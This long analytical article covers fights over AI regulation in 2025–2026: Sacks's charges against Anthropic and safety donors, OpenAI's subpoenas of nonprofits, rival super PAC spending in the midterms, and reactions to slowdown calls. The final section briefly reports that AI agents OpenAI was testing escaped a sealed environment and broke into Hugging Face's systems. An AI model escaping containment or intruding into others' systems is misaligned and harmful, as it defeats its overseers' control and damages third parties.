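Anthropic's influence is an even poorer explanation for state regulation as a whole. Thirty-eight states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. The measures covered subjects as varied as deepfakes and government use of AI, and Anthropic had publicly campaigned for very few of them.

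Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in a statement on 21 October that he would prefer a single federal standard and that SB 53 exempted smaller companies. He also said that harming start-ups would make no commercial sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. That is true of start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models, but those that train their own models are competitors. For them, SB 53's exemption, which is based on revenue, is the better answer.

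In a later post Sacks complained that Anthropic had consistently positioned itself as a foe of the Trump administration. Zeff said that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't involve making an enemy of the federal government. His point counts against a plan to capture federal regulators, but a company on bad terms with the federal government could still hope to benefit from California laws. Sacks denied that the government was targeting Anthropic, and pointed out that it had approved the company's Claude models for use by federal agencies.

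Sacks offered no private message or other sign that Clark did not mean what he wrote. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2025), judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the two sides disagree about what AI will become. Sacks expected gradual improvement in a competitive market and thought the predictions of catastrophe already looked wrong. Someone with that forecast needs another explanation for Clark's alarm, and money is the obvious one. Albergotti relied on his own experience of weighing what companies tell him, and so did Zeff, who was in the audience and thought the speech genuine.

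Albergotti quotes Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator who agrees that Anthropic's employees are worried. But Shapira objects that the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem while continuing to build AI, which makes it seem acceptable for everyone else to build it too. Unlike Sacks, who thought Anthropic exaggerated the danger, Shapira thinks the company does not act as if it believed its own warnings.

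Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI and a former partner at a16z, widened the argument from Anthropic to AI safety organisations. He called them out of touch and urged them to talk to "people in the real world using, selling, adopting AI". He could be right about that even if nobody in those organisations gains financially. Clark had similarly told his own audience of insiders to spend less time promoting their own theories of how AI might go wrong and more time hearing what worries other people.

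### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November, Sacks turned his criticism from one company to the whole AI safety movement. He argued on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich effective altruists had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI with "propaganda money" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology and media researcher who had spent years mapping what she calls the AI existential risk ecosystem. Her map covers hundreds of entities, including university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs. She traced much of their money to four donors: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who is in prison for fraud. By her count, the four had given a total of more than $1 billion to efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI, and Moskovitz's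 Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest source.

The concentration is real and not a secret. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, treats these funders and the groups they support as a distinct branch of philanthropy, and Siméon Campos runs an AI safety organisation.

The $1 billion total covers many years. Open Philanthropy had been making grants on AI risk since 2015, so it works out at roughly $100 million a year. The total also depends heavily on how one counts Buterin's 2021 gift of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute, which was reportedly worth about $665 million. At that value, the gift alone would be most of $1 billion, and Open Philanthropy could be the largest donor "by far" only if the total were well above $1 billion. Either the real total is much higher than the stated figure, or that figure includes only part of Buterin's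 gift.

Sacks's phrase "propaganda money" fits only the part of the $1 billion that paid for campaigns and publicity. That part might be large, but its size can't be worked out from the total. The phrase "study or mitigate" also covers research that persuades hardly anyone, such as a mathematician's work on why neural networks misbehave. A full list of Open Philanthropy's grants in this field would include its grant to OpenAI and the $55 million it gave in 2019 to start Jason Matheny's think tank at Georgetown, which became known for its research on China's technology industry.

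Weiss-Blatt had given better evidence of propaganda in some earlier posts. According to Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, which summarises them, she found that two groups, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory, used surveys to test which messages best convinced people that AI could cause human extinction. The groups compared results by age, sex and party. "Dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. Political campaigns and advertisers routinely test messages, and people who believe a warning have good reason to look for the clearest way to put it. Still, this is deliberate persuasion, and readers are entitled to know when a phrase in a press release has been tested this way.

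Weiss-Blatt concludes that the ecosystem is "a top down one", not a grassroots movement. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that it was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks thought. They are partly talking about different things. The money comes from the top, but a common donor does not prove that hundreds of organisations follow a common plan. Earlier disputes, such as those over whether to work with the AI companies, suggest that they often don't. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that the foundation saw enormous potential in AI as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them.

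### Whether the money explains public opinion

As evidence that the propaganda had worked, Sacks cited the share of respondents who thought that the benefits of AI outweighed its harms, which was 83 per cent in China and 39 per cent in the United States.

The same two figures appear in Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which took them from a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos. The survey question was whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and it did not mention extinction. The results from other countries do not fit Sacks's explanation well. Only 40 per cent of Canadians and 36 per cent of Dutch respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, although neither country was the main target of American AI safety campaigns. The figures were 80 per cent in Indonesia and 77 per cent in Thailand. Enthusiasm seems to be common in several fast-growing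 Asian economies, including China.

There are other reasons to be careful with the Chinese figure. The state controls what Chinese media publish about a technology it is promoting, and Ipsos warns that its online samples in China are more urban and better educated than the general population. The change over time is a bigger problem for Sacks's argument. The American figure rose by four points between 2022 and 2024, when extinction became a regular subject in the news.

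The nonpartisan Pew Research Center asks Americans a different question, whether they are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022. It jumped to 52 per cent in August 2023 and was 50 per cent in 2025. Both open letters came out in the spring of 2023, but tens of millions of people also first used ChatGPT in those months. It is impossible to separate the two causes using these figures, so the jump is not clear evidence for Sacks's claim. The share stayed flat after 2023, while the safety groups went on campaigning.

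In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were worried about AI. Fifty per cent of Italians were, the same share as Americans, along with 49 per cent of Australians. A theory that attributes the worry to a few American donors would have to explain why it is just as common in Italy.

A better test is what people worry about, because a successful campaign about extinction should have made them worry about extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 71 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61 per cent were concerned about the electricity it uses. Zeff cites another study in which American voters cared more about job losses and deepfakes than about catastrophic risks. Adelstein likewise told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI "are not the ones the billionaires talk about".

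So the donors' money can explain only a little of the general distrust, though it may explain more of the attention that extinction gets. Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that headlines about AI catastrophes make people more worried about them, and some of the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map work hard to produce such headlines.

Sacks, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, also had money at stake. On 30 November 2025 the New York Times reported, based on his financial disclosures, that he had kept 708 technology investments while working in the White House, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Many were software companies that advertise their use of AI. A spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules, and the White House had given him waivers after he agreed to sell certain holdings. The waivers made the arrangement lawful, but he still had a conflict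 of interest because he was advising the president on an industry in which he owned shares.

None of this shows that Sacks was insincere, and it does not make his polling figures wrong. He had argued for light regulation for years, as investors who believe in markets often do. But if $1 billion from people who mostly gave the money away is a reason to distrust the safety groups, then hundreds of investments that could rise in value are at least as good a reason to distrust Sacks. (He has since left the post and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), launched an AI super PAC of his own.)

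### OpenAI's subpoenas

Sacks could only ask people to believe him, but OpenAI could use the courts to compel answers from critics it suspected of taking a rival's money.

OpenAI had this power because of its fight with Elon Musk. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and by 2025 it was trying to restructure so that its commercial arm could raise money more freely. Musk sued to stop the change. Many nonprofits separately opposed it, arguing to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that OpenAI's charitable assets belonged to the public. OpenAI then countersued Musk, alleging that his lawsuits, public attacks and $97.4 billion bid for the company in February 2025 were a campaign of harassment to help his AI company, xAI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss that claim on 12 August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI’s Harassment Claim* (2025).

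If Musk had secretly been paying nonprofits to attack OpenAI, the payments would have been good evidence of harassment, so OpenAI's lawyers began sending subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testimony. In American civil cases, a lawyer can issue a subpoena without asking a judge. A recipient may object in writing, and the other side must then either negotiate or ask a court to enforce the subpoena. A recipient who ignores it can be held in contempt.

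NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) names them. Encode, The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity work on AI. The others were Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the campaign group Ekō and the San Francisco Foundation, a large community charity that is not an AI safety group.

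Encode had three full-time employees. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, had worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and later helped get SB 53 passed. In August, while the legislature was still considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to his home at dinner time with a subpoena addressed to him personally. Encode also received a subpoena. Calvin said nothing publicly about the demand for his messages on SB 53 until October because he did not want to distract from the bill.

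After Calvin spoke out, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the list of what the company had requested. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a fierce critic of OpenAI, transcribed it in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*. Five of the nine requests concerned Musk, in some cases together with Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. They covered donations from Musk, for instance, and any part he had played in founding Encode. A sixth concerned bids for OpenAI. The remaining three had no such limits:

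- documents showing all of Encode's funders, with the amount and date of every contribution
- all documents about OpenAI's governance and structure, or possible changes to them
- all documents about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI

OpenAI made similar demands of other groups. It asked The Midas Project for all its funding sources and everything it had about the restructuring. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder and only employee, said this in practice meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former OpenAI employee the group had spoken to about it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly had to look for documents on SB 1047, which had failed almost a year earlier, and on AB 501, a California bill that might have blocked the restructuring.

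### Kwon's reasons and the groups' replies

Kwon first pointed to a legal brief that Encode had filed as an outside party in support of some of Musk's arguments. He thought it odd for a safety organisation to side with Musk, and said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with third parties "who have a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He called subpoenas a routine step in litigation. He said that some of the other groups seemed to be newly formed and had run campaigns that supported Musk's position, which raised questions about funding and coordination.

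It was reasonable to ask about Musk's money, because he was trying to damage OpenAI, had a competing company, and had given money through his foundation to the Future of Life Institute, which makes grants to other organisations. A question about Musk was at least sensible for the institute's president, Max Tegmark, who personally received a subpoena in August.

Kwon had little basis for suspecting most of the other groups beyond their agreement with Musk about the restructuring. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher at MIT, replied that most people who work on AI safety were sceptical of it, so a secret backer was not needed to explain the groups' views. Michael Page, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, added that Encode's brief already contained information on its funding and that at least three of the other groups, including The Midas Project, had filed no brief. All of these groups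 had criticised OpenAI's plans. Page disclosed that he had worked with several of the groups on an open letter against the restructuring.

The groups denied any connection to Musk. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to anyone there. According to Futurism, Johnston said that his group had never talked to Musk or taken his money, and that it had described Musk's management of xAI as so bad that it made OpenAI look saintly. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI's representatives at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. The groups are interested parties, but their denials are specific enough that a single bank record could have disproved any of them, and OpenAI does not seem to have published one.

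The demand about SB 53 is the hardest part to explain by the Musk lawsuit. It covers everything Encode had written about the bill, with Musk's possible involvement as just one example. Kwon said that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate the scope down, which is a fair description of civil litigation. But Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had been asking who was funding Encode's efforts on both the lawsuit and SB 53, so the bill itself evidently interested the company.

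He said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments to make it consistent with other standards. OpenAI did evaluation work with the federal government, and Calvin said that one of those comments, in a letter to Governor Newsom, would have exempted any company doing such work from all the bill's requirements.

People disagreed about whether OpenAI's leaders had set out to intimidate anyone. Calvin thought they had. Timothy Lee, a journalist who said he had never heard of a company behaving this way in 20 years of covering similar cases, thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, found Lee's description of "scorched-earth" tactics extremely hyperbolic. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and said he was possibly risking his whole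 career by saying so. Kwon defended the subpoenas in full, which makes Lee's explanation less convincing, although Kwon may have defended the lawyers' work without having ordered it.

### What the courts decided

Calvin and Mowshowitz both wrote that a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI for how it gathered evidence, but the judge's remarks were about a somewhat different dispute. OpenAI had said that Musk tried and failed to recruit Zuckerberg for his bid, and it wanted Meta's documents about this. Meta told OpenAI to get them from Musk (Malay Mail, 2025). In August the judge said he was reconsidering his earlier permission to investigate the bid because he had seen how much OpenAI was trying to obtain through it. On 29 August he ruled that further investigation of the bid and of Meta's role would have to wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

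The ruling undercut some of OpenAI's requests to the nonprofits, since their subpoenas also asked about the bid and about Meta. Gonzalez Rogers's decision to postpone OpenAI's harassment claims until after the first phase of the trial also undercut some requests, because evidence that Musk had paid OpenAI's critics would mainly have mattered to those claims. *Sam Altman finally stood up to Elon Musk* describes the postponement as a small win for Musk.

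No judge appears to have ruled on OpenAI's demands to Encode or The Midas Project. Encode's lawyers objected to handing over private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. According to Kwon, Encode's lawyer said some of the material did not exist and refused to provide the rest, and the period for gathering evidence then closed. If OpenAI had gone to court to enforce its request for the SB 53 messages, it would have had to explain how they related to Musk.

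Musk lost in May 2026, when a federal jury unanimously found that he had filed his claims too late, as the Washington Examiner's *Musk lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets dismissed* recounts. The verdict did not concern who funds AI safety groups.

### What the demands cost

Groups that Sacks accused of spreading propaganda could reply or ignore him, but groups that OpenAI subpoenaed had to find a lawyer whether or not the company's suspicion was true. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that complying would require expensive searches and that fighting the demands in court would cost just as much. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

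Johnston also tried to buy legal insurance for the Midas Project, but every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He pointed out that making an organisation uninsurable is another way to restrict what it can say.

The subpoena also put confidential sources at risk. Johnston's group had published a long report on OpenAI that drew on private conversations with former employees, and a full response would have given OpenAI records of those conversations. Former employees who heard about this might well hesitate to talk to a nonprofit again. Many of the nonprofit leaders Zeff contacted that week would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation. Sacks's posts may have contributed to their fear, because he held public office and advised a president who could cause trouble for an organisation without needing a subpoena.

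Unlike an accusation on X, a legal demand for information can settle a question of fact, such as whether Musk funded Encode. A narrow request on that point would have been easy to answer. Calvin conceded that OpenAI might have been acting in good faith if it had asked Encode only about its funders and its contacts with Musk. Johnston said he wouldn't have minded a question about Musk either. He told Field that if Musk were funding his group, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it," and added that OpenAI could have looked up the group's tax filing, which showed income of less than $75,000 the year before.

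## Election spending on AI by both sides, 2026

When David Sacks complained of "propaganda money" in November 2025, both sides of the AI regulation debate were already preparing to spend openly on the 2026 US congressional elections. Investors and an OpenAI executive funded one network of political groups, while Anthropic, some of its staff and other people worried about AI funded the other. People on each side called the other a wealthy special interest, and this time election law gave the public some of the financial records needed to check those claims.

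### The two networks

Both networks combine super PACs with nonprofits. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, but it may not coordinate with candidates and must name its donors in filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code may also spend on politics, as long as politics is not its main activity, and it can keep its donors secret. If such a nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing names only the nonprofit. Critics call money from these undisclosed donors "dark money".

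Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, supports candidates who want light national rules for AI in place of stricter state laws. It works through two affiliated super PACs, Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. It also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that runs ads about AI policy. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) traces $100 million of the network's money to a large venture capital firm, which other reports identify as a16z. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. OpenAI says it is independent of Leading the Future, although OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group.

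Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, former members of Congress from opposite parties, lead the rival network, which wants stricter rules. The network is centred on Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that funds three super PACs: Public First, Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats) and Defending Our Values (for Republicans). Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026), Anthropic says the group cannot use either gift to influence an election. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million of his own.

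The table draws on those reports, on Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and on NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated article published in the days after the vote. Most of the figures come from FEC filings, and some from the groups themselves.

| | Leading the Future network | Public First network | Source |
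|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million | Scripps News |
| Main named donors | a16z and its founders, $100 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million (not for elections); Dario Amodei, $1 million | Los Angeles Times; PYMNTS; Sledge |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| Spent on Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him | NDTV Profit |
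| Candidates for Congress | Backed 48; 41 won, two races undecided | Backed 17; 10 won | NDTV Profit |

The committees' post-election reports, due in December, may change these totals. Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, notes that the main committee's filing showed only $50.3 million. The rest presumably went to other parts of the network or had only been promised.

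Public First's figures are hard to reconcile. Half of the $80 million it raised came from Anthropic and could not be spent on electioneering. That leaves $40 million, but the group says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms. It may have raised more money late in the campaign, and its super PACs had some separate donors. The $63 million may also include issue advertising that did not legally count as election spending.

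Even so, by these counts the safety side outspent the industry side, although it had publicly presented itself as the poorer side. Both spent far less than Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the election, and the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which spent $166 million.

### "Big Tech" and the effective altruists

Public First Action presented its campaign as a fight against "Big Tech". Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* pointed out that the group's only disclosed donor at the time was Anthropic, a technology company then worth $380 billion. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it had no obvious reason to be hard on a safety group.)

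On the other side, Sacks had already popularised the claim that rich effective altruists were paying for a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Leading the Future's strategists, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, said in January that lawmakers must not let "demagoguery" distract them. They said they wanted a national framework that would let the country benefit from AI.

The "special interest" label fits Leading the Future's main donors well. a16z owns stakes in AI companies, Brockman helps run one, and both could gain materially from the lighter rules the network wants. This makes the network an almost clear-cut failure under Jeffrey Berry's test for a public interest group.

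Public First's donors have more mixed financial interests. Anthropic and its employees who own shares could gain if new rules hurt competitors more than they hurt Anthropic. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000, has no such obvious stake. He told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending, especially by the "OpenAI/a16z PAC".

Campaign finance watchdogs were less interested in the difference between the two sides. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) groups OpenAI, Anthropic and a16z's founders together as "Big AI", a small group of corporate special interests that had given more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms. The centre objects to the system that lets a few rich people pay for so much of the debate, and this objection applies to Anthropic whether or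 not its policies are good. But the $180 million includes money given for opposite purposes, and in the most expensive race the two networks were spending to counter each other.

Voters heard little of this argument. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives*, which also uses the "special interests" label, found that the industry groups' advertisements usually avoided their donors' main issues. The groups told Democrats that a candidate would stand up to Trump and told Republicans that Trump had endorsed one. Safety-side advertising could be just as generic. One advertisement for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, consisted of Trump's praise for her.

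Some campaigns did address AI. Birnbaum, in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, describes a Public First campaign that promoted Senator Pete Ricketts's support for keeping AI chips from China. But a network that wins by campaigning on other issues cannot easily claim that voters endorsed its AI policy.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the state's main AI safety law, the RAISE Act. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for the 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan, and Leading the Future made him its first major target.

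Much of the advertising against Bores was about his former job rather than his law. He had worked for Palantir, a data company whose software the federal immigration enforcement agency uses, and that association could seriously hurt him among Manhattan Democrats. Bores said he had left the company because of its immigration work.

The sponsors, however, were unlikely critics of Palantir. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker* lists the company's co-founder Joe Lonsdale and its chief executive, Alex Karp, among Leading the Future's main backers. A voter who knew this could still have counted the Palantir job against Bores, but would also have had good reason to think that the ad's funders objected to something else.

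This spending is unusually good evidence of insincerity. It is hard to explain why Palantir's founder would pay to warn voters about someone who had worked there unless the real complaint was about AI regulation.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him, almost twice the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him. (Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the race, $21.3 million.) Another super PAC, DREAM NYC, had such close ties to Bores's campaign that a government accountability group raised concerns about illegal coordination. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his loss, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Big Tech's coffers had "buried" him, which leaves out the spending on his behalf.

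So the AI industry did not simply outspend him, and these totals don't show what decided the race. Attack advertisements may have worked better than supportive ones, or voters may just have preferred Lasher. Leading the Future could still claim a success if its aim was to frighten other legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, told WIRED that the group wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of taking political risks for AI safety. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* repeats her remarks.

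NDTV Profit reports that the winning campaign also mobilised AI safety advocates and angered OpenAI's employees so much that Brockman backed out of a second planned gift of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

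### The November results

After the primaries, both networks became cautious. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's choice of safe seats therefore explains much of its record of 41 winners out of 48.

Leading the Future's largest general election bet was on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future and a closely linked super PAC had spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on her, according to different counts. Winning candidates backed by Public First included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

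Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", which overstates his side's success. Democrats won almost everywhere in November, including places where AI played little part, and several Republicans backed by Public First lost. The industry did face hostility. Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. But people who oppose a data centre near their homes mostly give environmental and quality-of-life reasons, and neither network had made those concerns its focus.

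It is also unclear how much Leading the Future's spending influenced policy. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's new governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat among its top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". The network's spending may be more effective at stopping bills. Its spokesman Jesse Hunt pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and a donor with access to a few senators has a fair chance of blocking or weakening it.

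### The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, tried to show that the safety side had far more money behind it than any super PAC. The group's president, Aiden Buzzetti, alleges in the summary of its paper *The $43 Billion Machine* that effective altruist donors and the people behind Anthropic have built a huge political and philanthropic operation for left-of-centre causes. He says they have already "deployed" $5.9 billion and committed another $37.8 billion.

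The $37.8 billion, about 86 per cent of the total, is an estimate of future gifts. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* explains the calculation. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. Forbes estimated that each owned about 1.8 per cent of the company, so at Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion, each pledge would be worth roughly $5.4 billion.

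The founders did not promise this money to AI safety or to Democrats. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports hopes that Anthropic's staff will give to causes such as global health and animal welfare. It also quotes the US Treasury secretary as saying at least one co-founder would donate to Trump Accounts, the administration's savings programme for children.

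The estimate also depends on Anthropic's share price. When the company went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the same pledges were worth $112 billion. The "machine" would have grown from about $43 billion to nearly $118 billion by the Project's method, without any new donations.

The $5.9 billion is real spending, but most of it was not about AI. About $3.9 billion of it is grants from Coefficient Giving. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving has gone to global health, including work against malaria and vitamin A deficiency. In the press release *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, Buzzetti nevertheless describes the whole sum, including the malaria money, as spent "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". The summary gives no separate total for AI.

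Democrats supposedly received 99.8 per cent of the $611 million in political donations. The summary applies that percentage to the whole donor network, while the press release applies it only to Anthropic's founders, board and employees. Both could be true, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if two such different groups had given the same share to Democrats.

The network is also loose. It includes Reed Hastings, a Netflix co-founder who sits on Anthropic's board, and Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder. Hoffman has long given to Democrats for reasons unrelated to AI, and he has argued publicly against slowing AI development. The network also includes Sam Bankman-Fried, who said in 2022 that he had secretly given Republicans about as much as he gave Democrats. If he was telling the truth, public records understate the Republican share.

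Buzzetti is right that Moskovitz has given $135 million to Democrats and nothing to Republicans, by the Project's count, and that Coefficient Giving pays for fellowships that place AI specialists in government. A Republican senator might reasonably want to know both facts before hiring a fellow. But they are evidence of partisanship, and a partisan donor does not necessarily expect any private benefit. They also don't describe Public First very well, because it has a Republican co-leader and a super PAC for Republican candidates.

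Bull Moose Project's *about us* page identifies it as a 501(c)(4), so it does not have to name its donors, and none appears to be publicly known. Its summary nevertheless calls for "sunlight on dark money pass-throughs", and the Project says it is inspired by Theodore Roosevelt, who wanted campaigns to account for their money. It has campaigned for antitrust action against large technology companies, so it is not an obvious front for them.

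### What each side failed to disclose

Build American AI said it had signed up more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer found from Google and Meta advertising data that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign, or roughly a dollar a name. The advertisements had received 10 million to 12 million views by early March. Leading the Future's leaders later said the list had close to a million names.

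Carson called the list "vaporware". The people on it are mostly real, but it is doubtful that they all knew what they were supporting. Some of the advertisements invited people to help America "beat China", and one declared that "Congress must act now", which sounds like a call for regulation. But the group's template letter to legislators asked them to "clear away unnecessary regulations".

Build American AI also paid social media influencers to spread its message, and their posts did not name the group. This is closer to astroturfing than the mailing list is, because viewers could mistake the posts for the influencers' own opinions. It may well have been legal, since federal election rules do not clearly require influencers to say who paid for a political post.

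In April, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* credited the super PAC Leading the Future with disclosing all its donors, though it noted that the AI company Perplexity had given $100,000 through a separate entity. Leading the Future has looked less open since October, when Sledge reported that its network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleged that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment, and the FEC does not appear to have ruled on the allegation.

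Transformer worked out in April that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs from donors it would not name. The money could not have been Anthropic's, because Anthropic had barred the group from spending its gift on federal elections. The group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, yet it hid from voters who was paying to influence them. It could have named any donors who agreed. Cohen told Transformer that using a nonprofit this way "seems pretty standard", which is true in Washington.

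Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action mentioned the restriction until Transformer asked about it. Many news outlets had assumed that the company's $20 million would pay for campaign advertisements, and neither organisation corrected them for about two months. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* argues that the mistake helped Public First look like a match for Leading the Future.

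The restriction also matters less than it seems. Lawyers usually read the tax rules as requiring a 501(c)(4) to keep its political spending below half of its total spending. Every dollar of Anthropic's money that Public First Action spends on public education therefore lets it spend nearly a dollar more from other donors on elections.

No later total for the money from anonymous donors seems to have been published by November, but the amount was probably well above $5.5 million. Public First spent $15 million on Bores alone, and Anthropic's gifts could not pay for that. The named gifts that reporters had identified were much smaller. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), an automated comparison of 13 outlets' coverage, found that the outlets put the total from Anthropic employees at either $1.26 million or $2.2 million. Unless other named donors gave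 much more, anonymous donors paid for most of the campaign. Manhattan voters had no way to find out whether these donors were people like Cohen, with nothing to gain, or Anthropic shareholders.

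## The reaction to calls for a slowdown, autumn 2026

While the super PACs were buying advertisements for the midterms, one researcher's resignation set off a new argument about the motives of AI safety advocates. The events leading up to it began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing company. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of American AI developers published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", in a thread that has had more than 170 million views. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must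 Pace the Frontier", asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to let outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, work inside the companies.

### The charges

David Sacks, who by then chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers, replied on 13 September in a post that Townhall (2026) reprints. He told Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI to "go ahead". He argued that their two companies led the field, so they could slow down without a new approval process, an antitrust exemption or evaluators to police smaller competitors. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Sacks had also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a year earlier.

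The test is reasonable, and Anthropic did not obviously pass it. METR later studied the company's internal data from mid-August to late October and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. There was no sign in that estimate that Amodei's essay had slowed his own company.

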